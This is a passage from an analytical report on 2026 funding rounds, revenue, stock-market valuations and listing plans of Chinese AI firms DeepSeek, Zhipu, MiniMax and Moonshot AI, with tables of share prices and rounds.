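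Many of the others have business reasons to invest, as CATL and Tencent did in June. CXMT and SMIC, for example, could supply parts for the Chinese AI chips that DeepSeek may need. If DeepSeek spends an investor's money on that investor's products, some of the investment comes back as sales, so the investor can afford to pay more for the shares. TMTPost's Chinese edition reported that some people in the industry already worry about such circular investment. Technology companies supplied 41.9% of the round, so this is a reason to treat the 500 billion yuan valuation as somewhat generous.

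### The terms that carried over

As in June, investors in the new partnership have no votes, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. This includes the state-owned companies that invested through it.

Before the round, the registry listed contributions to the partnership of 6,000 yuan, of which a company controlled by Liang held 5,000 (83.33%). The investors' contributions raised the total to 3.439 billion yuan, as 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) reported. Liang's company is still a partner, with 0.0001%. If it makes the partnership's decisions, as the June arrangement and the investors' lack of votes both suggest, it controls the votes on 17% of DeepSeek with a contribution of a few thousand yuan.

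DeepSeek has now sold about a quarter of its shares to outsiders. Based on the estimates above for the first round, Liang's own share fell from about 82% to 68%. The votes he controls rose slightly, from about 91% to 92%, because the new partnership's votes more than made up for the dilution.

The November registry entry does not show whether the new investors also accepted the five-year lock-up, because registries do not record private agreements about when investors may sell.

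### DeepSeek's revenue

In the summer of 2026, The Information reported two very different revenue figures for DeepSeek: an annualised $400 million to $500 million, and about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for January to July.

Three people with knowledge of the matter attributed the annualised figure to sales through DeepSeek's application programming interface (API), a paid service that lets other companies' software use its models over the internet. The seven-month total was roughly ten times revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*.

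Both figures can be right only if sales grew extremely fast. Sales of $400 million a year are about $33 million a month. If DeepSeek had earned that much in both June and July, only $4 million of the seven-month total would remain for January through May. At $500 million a year, sales in June and July would exceed the seven-month total.

A smoother path fits better, with revenue growing by 87% every month from about $0.8 million in January to $33 million in July. The seven months would then total about $70.7 million, and January would be close to DeepSeek's 2025 average of about $0.6 million a month. June's sales would be only about $18 million, or $214 million annualised, so the July report would have to describe the first days of July rather than a completed month. It may also have counted something other than accounting revenue, such as advance payments from customers.

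The seven-month figure is better supported because it counts money earned over a known period and came with accounts for the same months. DeepSeek had a net loss of about 715 million yuan in that period, compared with 935 million in all of 2025, according to The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*. The annualised figure was probably extrapolated from a few very good weeks, and it reached the press while DeepSeek was looking for investors. It was still a better guide to where sales were heading.

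By late September, DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, partly because of a price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That is about $83 million a month, more than it had earned from January to July combined.

The price rise may explain most of this jump. On 17 August, DeepSeek began charging more for both of its main models. The price of a million tokens (words or fragments of words) of output from the smaller model, V4-Flash, rose from 2 yuan to 9 at peak times and 4.5 off-peak, based on the increases in 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). For V4-Pro, it rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Output therefore cost at least 2.25 times as much as before at any hour, while annualised revenue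 grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5, so customers may have been using the models no more than in July.

That would still be a good result for DeepSeek, since customers could have left. According to information from an investor meeting relayed by 东方财富网, demand and customer retention held steady after the change. DeepSeek also remained cheap compared with Moonshot, which charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.

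Selling access to its models through its API is very profitable in itself for DeepSeek. From January to July, the API's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 82.9%, compared with only 44.6% for the whole company. Even if all the revenue came from the API, at least 180 million yuan of direct costs must have come from elsewhere, probably largely from the free chatbot.

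DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the seven months, 23 times its revenue and up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Its net loss was much smaller because companies spread the cost of the chips they buy over several years in their accounts. At that rate of spending, the money from the second round alone would last more than five years, so DeepSeek either plans to spend much faster or is keeping a large reserve.

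### Preparations for a listing in Shanghai

DeepSeek began preparing to go public almost as soon as the first round closed. In July, The Information reported plans for a possible listing in Shanghai in 2027, and Bloomberg reported that the company might file before the end of 2026.

A company that wants to list on the mainland typically hires a securities firm to coach it on the requirements before it applies. In September, sources told Reuters that CITIC Securities would prepare DeepSeek's STAR Market listing and that the company wanted to begin the process in 2026, according to TechNode. The date, the amount to be raised and the target valuation were undecided. In November, a person familiar with the matter confirmed CITIC's appointment to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, as 郑 reported. DeepSeek has also recruited a former partner of the investment firm Hillhouse as chief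 financial officer, according to TMTPost's Chinese edition.

The reported dates are compatible if the coaching starts in 2026 and the formal application follows in 2027. On 19 November, 东方财富网 expected the application in 2027. DeepSeek had not confirmed any plan to list by then.

CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek for the stock market, and one of its entities owns about 1.3% of the company through the new partnership. Unless that entity only holds the shares for clients, CITIC will profit from a high offering price while helping DeepSeek set that price. A prospectus would at least give investors audited accounts, which they could use to check the leaked revenue figure of $1 billion a year.

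## Zhipu and MiniMax: prices set on the stock market

### The listings of 8 and 9 January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong one day apart and at nearly the same valuation. Zhipu sold about 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion ($557 million) at a valuation of about HK$51 billion ($6.5 billion). MiniMax charged HK$165 a share, the top of its price range, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026). It raised about HK$4.8 billion, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised it. MiniMax had roughly 309 million shares after the sale, so it was also worth about HK$51 billion. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, described the offering as "valued up to" HK$50.4 billion, but that figure is the value of the whole company.

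Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day of trading and MiniMax's rose 109%, to HK$345, according to The Decoder's *Minimax stock doubles on Hong Kong debut*. Zhang (2026) gave a closing price of HK$335 in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*, but National Business Daily also reported a rise of 109%, so HK$335 is probably a price from earlier in the day. At their first closing prices, MiniMax was worth about HK$107 billion and Zhipu about HK$58 billion. By late June, Zhipu was worth more than five times as much as MiniMax.

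### Zhipu's rise to HK$1 trillion

The market capitalisations below use the number of shares at the time. Zhipu had about 440 million shares at its listing, 446 million by the summer and 466 million after a placement in July. MiniMax had 309 million, 314 million and 349 million at the same stages.

| Date (2026) | Zhipu share price | Zhipu market capitalisation | MiniMax share price | MiniMax market capitalisation |
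|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$51 billion | HK$165 | HK$51 billion |
| January, first close | about HK$131 | HK$58 billion | HK$345 | HK$107 billion |
| March, MiniMax's peak | – | – | HK$1,330 | HK$417 billion |
| 29 May | HK$1,993 (day's high) | HK$889 billion | about HK$841 | HK$264 billion |
| 12 June | HK$1,097 | HK$489 billion | HK$396 | HK$124 billion |
| 15 June | HK$1,457 | HK$650 billion | about HK$425 | HK$133 billion |
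| 22 June | HK$2,410 | HK$1,075 billion | HK$616.50 | HK$193 billion |
| July, placement price | HK$1,588 | HK$740 billion | HK$268 | HK$94 billion |

Zhipu's shares briefly traded at 17 times their offer price at the end of May, valuing the company at more than HK$880 billion ($112 billion), according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026). Over the next two weeks, Zhipu's shares fell 45% and MiniMax's fell 53%. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) linked the slide to the approach of early July, when the first large investors in both companies would be free to sell. A broker's note from the same days cited money moving towards very large new listings, and SpaceX went public on 12 June.

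The next trading day, Monday 15 June, Zhipu's shares jumped 32.8% to HK$1,457, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). The company's market capitalisation that evening was:

HK$1,457 × 446 million shares = HK$650 billion, or about $83 billion.

News of DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at a little over $50 billion, reached China the following day. Zhipu was therefore worth about 60% more than DeepSeek when the Wall Street Journal called DeepSeek China's most valuable AI startup. Even at Friday's much lower price, before Monday's jump, Zhipu was worth $63 billion.

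A week later, on 22 June, the shares rose as much as 42% to HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) and many other articles used a figure of $128 billion, which is the HK$1 trillion milestone converted to US dollars. Zhipu was worth about $138 billion at the closing price and about $170 billion at the day's high.

Reports also differ on how far the shares had risen since January. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) said the closing price was about 2,400% above the offer price, while The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026) put the gain at 2,000%. The second figure is right, because the close of HK$2,410 was 20.7 times the offer price of HK$116.20, a rise of 1,974%. Caixin's figure fits the day's high much better than the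 close.

### What drove the June rally

On the morning of Saturday 13 June, while the stock exchange was closed, developers outside the United States learned that they were losing access to Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Caixin attributed this to an abrupt order from Washington. At 2:19 that afternoon, Zhipu announced that its new model, GLM-5.2, was open to all users, according to *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026), an analysis in the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅. Monday's jump was the market's first reaction to both events, so their effects on the price can't be separated.

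GLM-5.2 was a credible substitute. On Code Arena, where people compare models' coding work without knowing which model produced it, it ranked second to Fable 5 and first among models still available outside the United States. On FrontierSWE, a test of software projects that take hours, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about one percentage point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It also ran on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese makers, so customers had less reason to fear a similar cut-off. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that a subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium coding plans.

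Later that week, Elon Musk estimated on X that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". 虎嗅 thought the exchange had led investors to see Zhipu as a direct competitor to the American companies rather than a follower. But the exchange contained no new information about Zhipu's business, and Tang had an obvious interest in sounding confident.

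Another explanation is that both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, a list of large technology companies in Hong Kong, on 8 June, which meant that funds tracking the index had to buy their shares. Zhipu had also become available through Stock Connect, the link that lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares. The economist Pan Helin told National Business Daily that the market expected these investors to bring new demand. But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because Zhipu and MiniMax ended the week they joined the index at about half their late-May prices. Inclusion may therefore have strengthened the rally without starting it.

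MiniMax is a rough comparison for Zhipu because it joined the same index on the same day and had released a new model two weeks before GLM-5.2. Between 12 and 22 June, MiniMax's share price rose 56% and Zhipu's rose 120%, so a good part of Zhipu's gain was shared with its closest listed rival. The American cut-off may still explain some of that shared gain, since customers looking for a replacement could also choose MiniMax.

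### A price set by very few shares

When Zhipu listed, only about 11.7 million of its shares, or 2.67% of the company, could be freely sold. At the closing price on 22 June, those shares were worth about HK$28 billion. The other HK$1.05 trillion of Zhipu's market value came from applying the same price to shares that mostly could not be sold. The free float may have been larger by June, because Zhipu had issued a few million more shares since its listing, but Huxiu (虎嗅) still put it below 10%.

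Tian Feng, who heads a technology research institute, told National Business Daily that Zhipu's shares had gained 84% in a month on turnover of only 11.89%. Tian estimated that trades worth tens of billions of Hong Kong dollars had added hundreds of billions to the company's value. Because so little trading moved the price, a modest amount of selling could also erase the gain.

Pan also attributed the price mainly to scarcity, since investors wanted AI shares but there were very few companies like Zhipu to buy, and only a small part of Zhipu was for sale. He said the price was certainly part bubble. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether the rally reflected a real shift in technology or speculation in a thinly traded stock. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, asked whether the company could justify a valuation of $128 billion.

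虎嗅 made the best case for a real gain, based more on sales than on test scores. In the first quarter of 2026, Zhipu raised the price of its API by 83%, and customers used it five times as much as before. Like 虎嗅, Tian concluded from these figures that a company that can charge more and still sell more has some control over its prices. By March, Zhipu's cloud business had annualised revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan ($250 million), 60 times that of a year earlier. Even so, 虎嗅 calculated that a market capitalisation of HK$1 trillion was about 500 times that revenue, and that even if revenue doubled every year, the multiple would take five or six years to fall to those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

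These explanations are compatible. GLM-5.2 and the rising sales gave investors reasons to buy, and the shortage of shares made each purchase move the price further. The float was just as small on 12 June, when the price was falling, so scarcity alone would not explain why the jump came on 15 June. Sales alone would not explain why the company's value more than doubled in five trading days.

### The end of the lock-ups

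MiniMax's shares peaked before Zhipu's, at HK$1,330 in March, when the company was worth about HK$417 billion ($53 billion), slightly more than DeepSeek's valuation in June. By 29 May they had fallen to about HK$841, and on 12 June they closed at HK$396. They rallied the following week to HK$616.50, still less than half the March peak.

The first lock-up at both companies ended in early July. For six months, it had barred sales by cornerstone investors, who commit before an IPO to buying a fixed amount of stock. These investors were nearly the only ones who became free to sell at Zhipu, while many earlier shareholders also did at MiniMax. Chan (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* that 25.68 million of Zhipu's 446 million shares would become tradable, compared with 150 million of MiniMax's 314 million.

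That is less than 6% of Zhipu and almost half of MiniMax. Huxiu gave a similar figure for MiniMax, 46.44%, and estimated that the number of its tradable shares would grow almost tenfold. Another 12.44% was due to become tradable in October.

The difference comes largely from where the companies are registered. Zhipu is registered in mainland China, where the law bars shareholders from selling pre-IPO shares for a year after the IPO. MiniMax is registered in the Cayman Islands, where no such rule applies, so most of its early investors had agreed to wait only six months.

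Chan's article also quoted Stevan Tam of the brokerage Fulbright Financial, who expected investors to take profits and warned that new share placements would add to the pressure. Both companies sold new shares within days, with very different results.

Zhipu offered 19.8 million shares at HK$1,588 each on 9 July, to raise HK$31.4 billion ($4.0 billion). The price was 13% below the previous day's close, yet the existing shares rose by as much as 9% that morning, to HK$1,989 (Cao, 2026, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*). At its IPO, Zhipu had sold almost twice as many shares for about a seventh of the money.

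This sale is the best available check on Zhipu's market capitalisation. It worked much like a private funding round, because selected investors committed a large sum at a price fixed in advance. They bought more shares than had been freely tradable when Zhipu listed. The price valued Zhipu at HK$740 billion ($95 billion), including the new money. Outside investors had put about $4.4 billion into DeepSeek in June, at a little over half that valuation.

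The comparison somewhat overstates Zhipu's value relative to DeepSeek's. Zhipu's new shareholders could sell on the stock exchange, whereas DeepSeek's investors had accepted a five-year lock-up and had no votes, so they would have wanted a lower price for an equally good company. Even for 4% of Zhipu, investors paid 13% less than the market price, and a buyer of a much larger stake might have demanded a bigger discount. But they did pay $4 billion at a valuation far above DeepSeek's, so Zhipu's high valuation did not depend only on a few eager buyers in a thin market.

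MiniMax sold 35.6 million new shares on 14 July at HK$268 each, which raised HK$9.54 billion, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Two days later it issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price, here HK$335. The share sale and the bonds together raised about HK$16 billion ($2.0 billion). At HK$268 a share, MiniMax was worth HK$94 billion ($12 billion), including the new money. That share price was 62% above the offer price but about 80% below the March peak.

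MiniMax's fundraising diluted existing shareholders much more than Zhipu's did. MiniMax increased its share count by 11% to raise HK$9.5 billion, and the bonds could add another 19 million shares. Zhipu raised more than three times as much by increasing its share count by 4%.

On 13 July, while MiniMax's placement was under way, Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, described the company's falling share price and fresh selling after the lock-up. By contrast, Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, reported the same day that Zhipu was holding up while shares in chip designers and their suppliers fell.

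### Why the two companies diverged

The expected release of locked-up shares explains much of MiniMax's weakness in June and July. Investors who expect half a company's shares to become tradable have good reason to sell early, and Tian thought this accounted for most of MiniMax's discount at the time. It explains the spring decline less well, because MiniMax began to fall in March, about four months before the lock-up ended, while Zhipu rose to a record in May.

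Who held the newly released shares also mattered. A fund linked to Beijing's municipal government held 12 million of the 25.68 million shares released from Zhipu's lock-up, more than any other holder. Huxiu (虎嗅) expected a state-backed investor to keep its shares for strategic reasons. The MiniMax shareholders whose lock-up ended were mostly financial investors with large profits. Shen Meng, a director of the investment firm Chanson & Co, told National Business Daily that foreign investors in particular might sell to make room in their portfolios for SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

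Pricing gave investors another reason to prefer Zhipu. MiniMax launched its M3 model on 1 June at about twice the price of its predecessor, then permanently halved the price about a week later. Zhipu's customers had accepted an 83% price increase months earlier. MiniMax's shares lost half their value in the fortnight around the cut, but Zhipu's lost 45%, so the cut can explain only a small part of MiniMax's fall. It probably did more to keep MiniMax's shares from recovering as strongly as Zhipu's.

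虎嗅 also argued that Zhipu's business was harder to replace than MiniMax's. In 2025 about three quarters of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, mainly for banks, energy companies and government bodies that don't allow their data off site. MiniMax depended on consumer apps and on foreign customers, who supplied 73% of its revenue. Larger companies could copy the apps, and foreign governments could restrict them.

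The half-year accounts published in late August weaken this argument, because they show that the two businesses grew more alike in the months when their market values diverged. Zhipu's revenue from on-site installations fell by a fifth and made up 13.5% of the total, while almost all its growth came from the API, where customers can switch suppliers fairly easily. MiniMax's sales to businesses and developers rose eightfold and overtook its consumer sales, reaching 63% of revenue.

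Tian suggested a simpler difference, that MiniMax had not broken down its revenue by product. It had announced annualised revenue of more than $150 million for February, but investors could not tell which part of the business would bring in the money. Investors tend to pay less for growth they can't model. The August accounts gave a breakdown, but only for two broad categories.

### Plans to list in Shanghai

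Both companies also want to sell shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, and here too Zhipu had the easier path. The exchange has rules that let a mainland company list while losing money. Zhipu announced its plan on 1 June, and it went from registering for pre-listing coaching to having the coaching inspected in 11 days, a step that usually takes months.

MiniMax hired advisers and signed a coaching agreement on 31 May, a day before Zhipu's announcement. As a Cayman company already listed abroad, it faces a stricter test. It needs either a market capitalisation of at least 200 billion yuan, or one of at least 20 billion yuan and a finding by regulators that it has developed its own internationally leading technology.

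On 22 June MiniMax was worth about 167 billion yuan, not far short of the first threshold, but at the July placement price it was worth only 81 billion. With 349 million shares, it would need a share price of about HK$660 to qualify on size alone. 虎嗅 saw a risk of a vicious circle, in which a lower share price makes a Shanghai listing less likely, which in turn lowers the share price further. The second route remains open to MiniMax at almost any plausible share price, so whether this happens depends on how regulators judge its technology.

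Despite the fast start and the scarcity value of a double listing, Zhipu had no shares listed in Shanghai by the end of November. Its monthly share return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (Z.AI, 2026), lists only Hong Kong shares and unlisted ones.

### Revenue and losses

The gap in market value was far larger than any gap in sales. In the table, Zhipu's figures are converted from yuan. The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and an accounting charge explained below.

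| | Zhipu, 2025 | MiniMax, 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2026 | MiniMax, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $107 million | $79 million | $141 million | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 132% | 159% | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 41% | 25% | 26% | 18% |
| Net loss | $699 million | $1,872 million | $307 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | – | – | $291 million | $293 million |

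Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and a net loss of 4.72 billion yuan in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of 954 million yuan and a net loss of 2.07 billion yuan, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Both Zhipu and MiniMax had more revenue in those six months than in all of 2025. Zhipu's revenue was about a fifth higher than MiniMax's, and their adjusted losses were almost the same, but the stock market valued Zhipu at five and a half times as much as MiniMax on 22 June.

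MiniMax's loss for 2025 was nearly 24 times its revenue, and CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) noted that it had quadrupled in a year. Much of the loss came from the accounting for preferred shares rather than from spending. Before the IPO, investors held preferred shares that MiniMax might have had to buy back, so it recorded them as a debt. When the company became more valuable, that debt grew and the increase counted as a loss. The debt stood at $3.6 billion at the end of 2025 and disappeared at the listing, when the preferred shares turned into ordinary ones.

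Zhipu's accounts contained a similar item. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was 12% smaller than a year earlier, but its adjusted loss, which excludes the item, was 12% larger. MiniMax's net loss shrank by 11%, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. The adjusted figures are a better guide to what the businesses cost to run, although they exclude share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders.

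MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports no sales in 2022, $3.5 million in 2023 and $30.5 million in 2024. The share of sales from outside mainland China fell from 72% in the first half of 2025 to 61% a year later, because domestic sales grew faster.

Zhipu's growth came almost entirely from its API and related cloud services, whose revenue rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reported in March that more than 242,000 developers were paying for its coding plan, and that a 30% price rise in February had not deterred them. By late August, the API's average price had roughly doubled since the start of the year, and use had grown more than fortyfold.

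Zhipu's cloud business is less profitable than the one it replaced. Its gross margin was 24.6%, which is why Zhipu's overall gross margin fell even as the cloud margin improved. DeepSeek's leaked accounts showed a gross margin of 82.9% for its API, though the true difference may be smaller because companies can assign computing costs in different ways. At its present margin, Zhipu would need very large sales volumes to cover its research and development, on which it spent 2.13 billion yuan in six months, more than twice its revenue.

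Zhipu's July placement was well timed. At the end of June, the company had 4.0 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover about a year of adjusted losses, and 2.2 billion yuan in bank loans. The placement raised about 27 billion yuan. MiniMax was under less pressure, with $1.3 billion in cash and investments, enough for more than two years at the same rate of loss.

Analysts expected Zhipu to bring in 5 billion yuan of revenue in 2026 and make an adjusted profit by 2028, according to Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). To meet the revenue forecast, Zhipu would have to sell about 4 billion yuan of services in the second half of the year, more than four times what it sold in the first.

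### Market values in September and December

By 31 August, Zhipu had lost nearly half its value since the June peak, Stockopedia reported. That implies a value at the start of September of a little over HK$560 billion ($72 billion) if the peak is taken as the 22 June close, or about HK$700 billion ($89 billion) if it is taken as that day's high. The lower figure is about equal to the 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) valuation that DeepSeek was then seeking from new investors. DeepSeek's last completed round still valued it at about $52 billion, so Zhipu remained ahead at prices investors had paid. MiniMax was worth far less, at about $12 billion in its July placement.

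Zhipu's shares seem to have fallen much further in the autumn. Its November return lists 20.14 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50. Companies normally set such a price above the market price. The shares cost well over HK$892.50 at the end of August, and the bonds were outstanding by the start of November, so the share price probably dropped below HK$892.50 in September or October. At HK$892.50 each, the 488 million shares Zhipu had in November would be worth HK$435 billion ($56 billion).

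DeepSeek's second round valued it at about $90 billion. For Zhipu to match that, its shares would have to trade at about HK$1,440, or 61% above the bonds' conversion price. DeepSeek had therefore very likely overtaken Zhipu by the time it completed the round in October, even in a ranking that includes listed companies.

Zhipu's share price was volatile enough in the following weeks that the gap could have changed quickly. The company released its next model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. Two days later its shares were down more than 11% during trading, and on 27 November they were up more than 20%, according to headlines collected in 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (马, 2026) reported a further 3% gain on 3 December, and the shares rose another 2% the next day.

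MiniMax moved more in those two days. It rose over 19% on 3 December and over 17% on 4 December, about 40% in total, while the wider Hong Kong market fell, according to 马 and 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026). On the second day the shares were at one point up more than 40%. 钛媒体 linked that jump to the release of M4, MiniMax's new open-weight model, which already ran on Chinese chips. MiniMax's share price would still have to reach about HK$2,000, 50% above its March peak, for the company to be worth as much as DeepSeek.

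Zhipu's largest lock-up ends on 8 January 2027, a year after the listing, when its early shareholders become free to sell. The company had 263 million Hong Kong shares in November, of which it had sold roughly 85 million to the public and to selected investors since January. Up to about 178 million more shares, over a third of the company, could then reach the market, more than MiniMax's lock-up released in July.

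## Moonshot AI: from $4.3 billion to about $50 billion in under a year

At the end of December 2025, Moonshot AI raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. IDG Capital led the round with $150 million, and Alibaba and Tencent also took part. Zhipu and MiniMax went public the next month, but Moonshot had chosen to stay private. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote in an internal letter that the company had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*. By early October 2026, its reported valuation was about $50 billion, and it had applied to list in Hong Kong.

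### Asking prices and closed rounds

Moonshot spent most of 2026 negotiating with investors. The press often quoted the price of the next round before the previous one had closed, but only closed rounds show what investors paid.

In late February, TechNode (2026) reported that Moonshot was about to raise more than $700 million, above its target, from a group led by Alibaba, Tencent, Wuyuan Capital and Ji'Investment. Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026) gave the February round's valuation as $10 billion. In March, the company was discussing raising up to $1 billion more at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026).

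On 6 May, LatePost reported that Moonshot had nearly completed a $2 billion round at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Meituan Dragonball, the delivery company's investment arm, led the round with over $200 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026). The March and May figures may reflect the same price, since $18 billion before the investment plus $2 billion of new money makes $20 billion.

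That round took almost two more months to close. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reported on 30 June that it had closed only recently. By then Moonshot was already seeking a valuation of $30 billion, a target that *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026) had reported on 8 June. The $30 billion that the South China Morning Post compared with DeepSeek's valuation in mid-June was therefore an asking price. The highest valuation investors had agreed to was about $20 billion, and they may not have paid their money in yet.

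The next round had a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion. Moonshot had wanted $1 billion to $2 billion but raised $3.5 billion by late July, as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) The post-money valuation was:

$31.5 billion + $3.5 billion = $35 billion.

The new investors therefore bought a tenth of the company. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* named the state AI fund, which also invested in DeepSeek, as one of the round's reported leaders. Some later articles, including Kitson's, put Moonshot's valuation in this round at $31.5 billion, which excludes the new money.

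Moonshot immediately sought a final private round at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion. It told investors the round would close on 27 August, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. But LatePost reported on 2 September that the round was still in progress, in an article republished as 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Reuters called it "ongoing" the next day, in a report carried as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. On 6 October, Bloomberg's sources said the round had closed and had raised the valuation to about $50 billion, according to البيان's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026).

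The round therefore very probably closed, but the evidence is weaker than for DeepSeek's rounds, where stock-exchange filings and the company registry support the leaked prices. The investors and the sum raised are not public, and without the sum, the July investors' gain is unclear. If $50 billion was still the pre-money valuation, their shares had risen 43% in about two months. If it included, say, $3 billion of new money, the existing shares were worth $47 billion and had risen 34%.

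| Date (2026 unless stated) | Valuation | New money | Lead investors | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.3 billion | $500 million | IDG Capital | closed | The Star |
| February | $10 billion | more than $700 million | Alibaba, Tencent, Wuyuan, Ji'an | closed | Invezz, TechNode |
| March | about $18 billion | up to $1 billion | – | in talks | China Daily |
| May | more than $20 billion | $2 billion | Meituan Dragonball | closed by 30 June | CnTechPost, 李 |
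| 8 June | up to $30 billion | not given | – | in talks | Jiang |
| 30 June | $31.5 billion pre-money | $1–2 billion sought | – | in talks | 李, KrASIA |
| Late July | $35 billion post-money | $3.5 billion | state AI fund, among others | closed | KrASIA |
| July to September | $50 billion pre-money | not given | – | in talks | KrASIA, 华尔街见闻 |
| 6 October | about $50 billion | not public | not public | closed, according to unnamed sources | البيان |

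The last valuation is nearly 12 times the first, but part of the increase is cash from investors. CnTechPost counts $1.9 billion raised in January and February, apparently including the $500 million reported in December. Adding the May and July rounds brings the new money raised after the December round to about $6.9 billion, excluding whatever the final round raised.

### The users Moonshot lost in 2025

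Kimi was once one of China's most popular chatbots, with more than 20 million monthly users. By the end of 2025 it had about 9 million, according to Sacra's company profile *Moonshot AI*. The profile links the decline to the growth of DeepSeek, whose R1 chatbot was free. Alibaba and Baidu were also catching up in reading very long documents, which had been Kimi's main attraction.

DeepSeek may not be the only reason Moonshot lost users. Moonshot spent about $100 million on advertising in 2024 and then cut back, so some of the users it gained through ads would probably have left anyway. Still, the episode shows that a large audience can be worth little when people can quickly switch to another free app.

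Moonshot's valuation still rose, from about $3.3 billion in mid-2024 to $4.3 billion at the end of 2025. The company was finding different customers. In July 2025 it released the weights of Kimi K2, which let developers adapt the model and run it themselves, and in November it released K2 Thinking. Its API revenue from abroad quadrupled between September and November, according to Yang's letter.

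Cheng reported in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* that by February 2026 Moonshot was telling investors it earned more abroad than in China. According to Sacra, more than 70% of the users who joined after K3 launched in July were outside China. Fortune (2026) reported that in the US, the coding startup Cursor had used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash used it for some of its simpler work.

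These customers are more valuable than users of a free chatbot because many of them pay. They aren't necessarily more loyal, since API customers can switch suppliers fairly easily.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July and published its weights ten days later. The company said K3 was better overall than every other model it had tested except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside rankings supported at least part of this claim. K3 came first on Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, which produces what users see on a website or app. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, placed it ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some tests, according to Stanciuc.

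The launch contributed to a fall in technology shares around the world. Zhipu's Hong Kong shares fell 40% in two days, which Fortune (2026) attributed to K3. At Zhipu's mid-July price, the drop was worth roughly $33 billion, about what private investors thought Moonshot was worth. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on restricted Nvidia chips.

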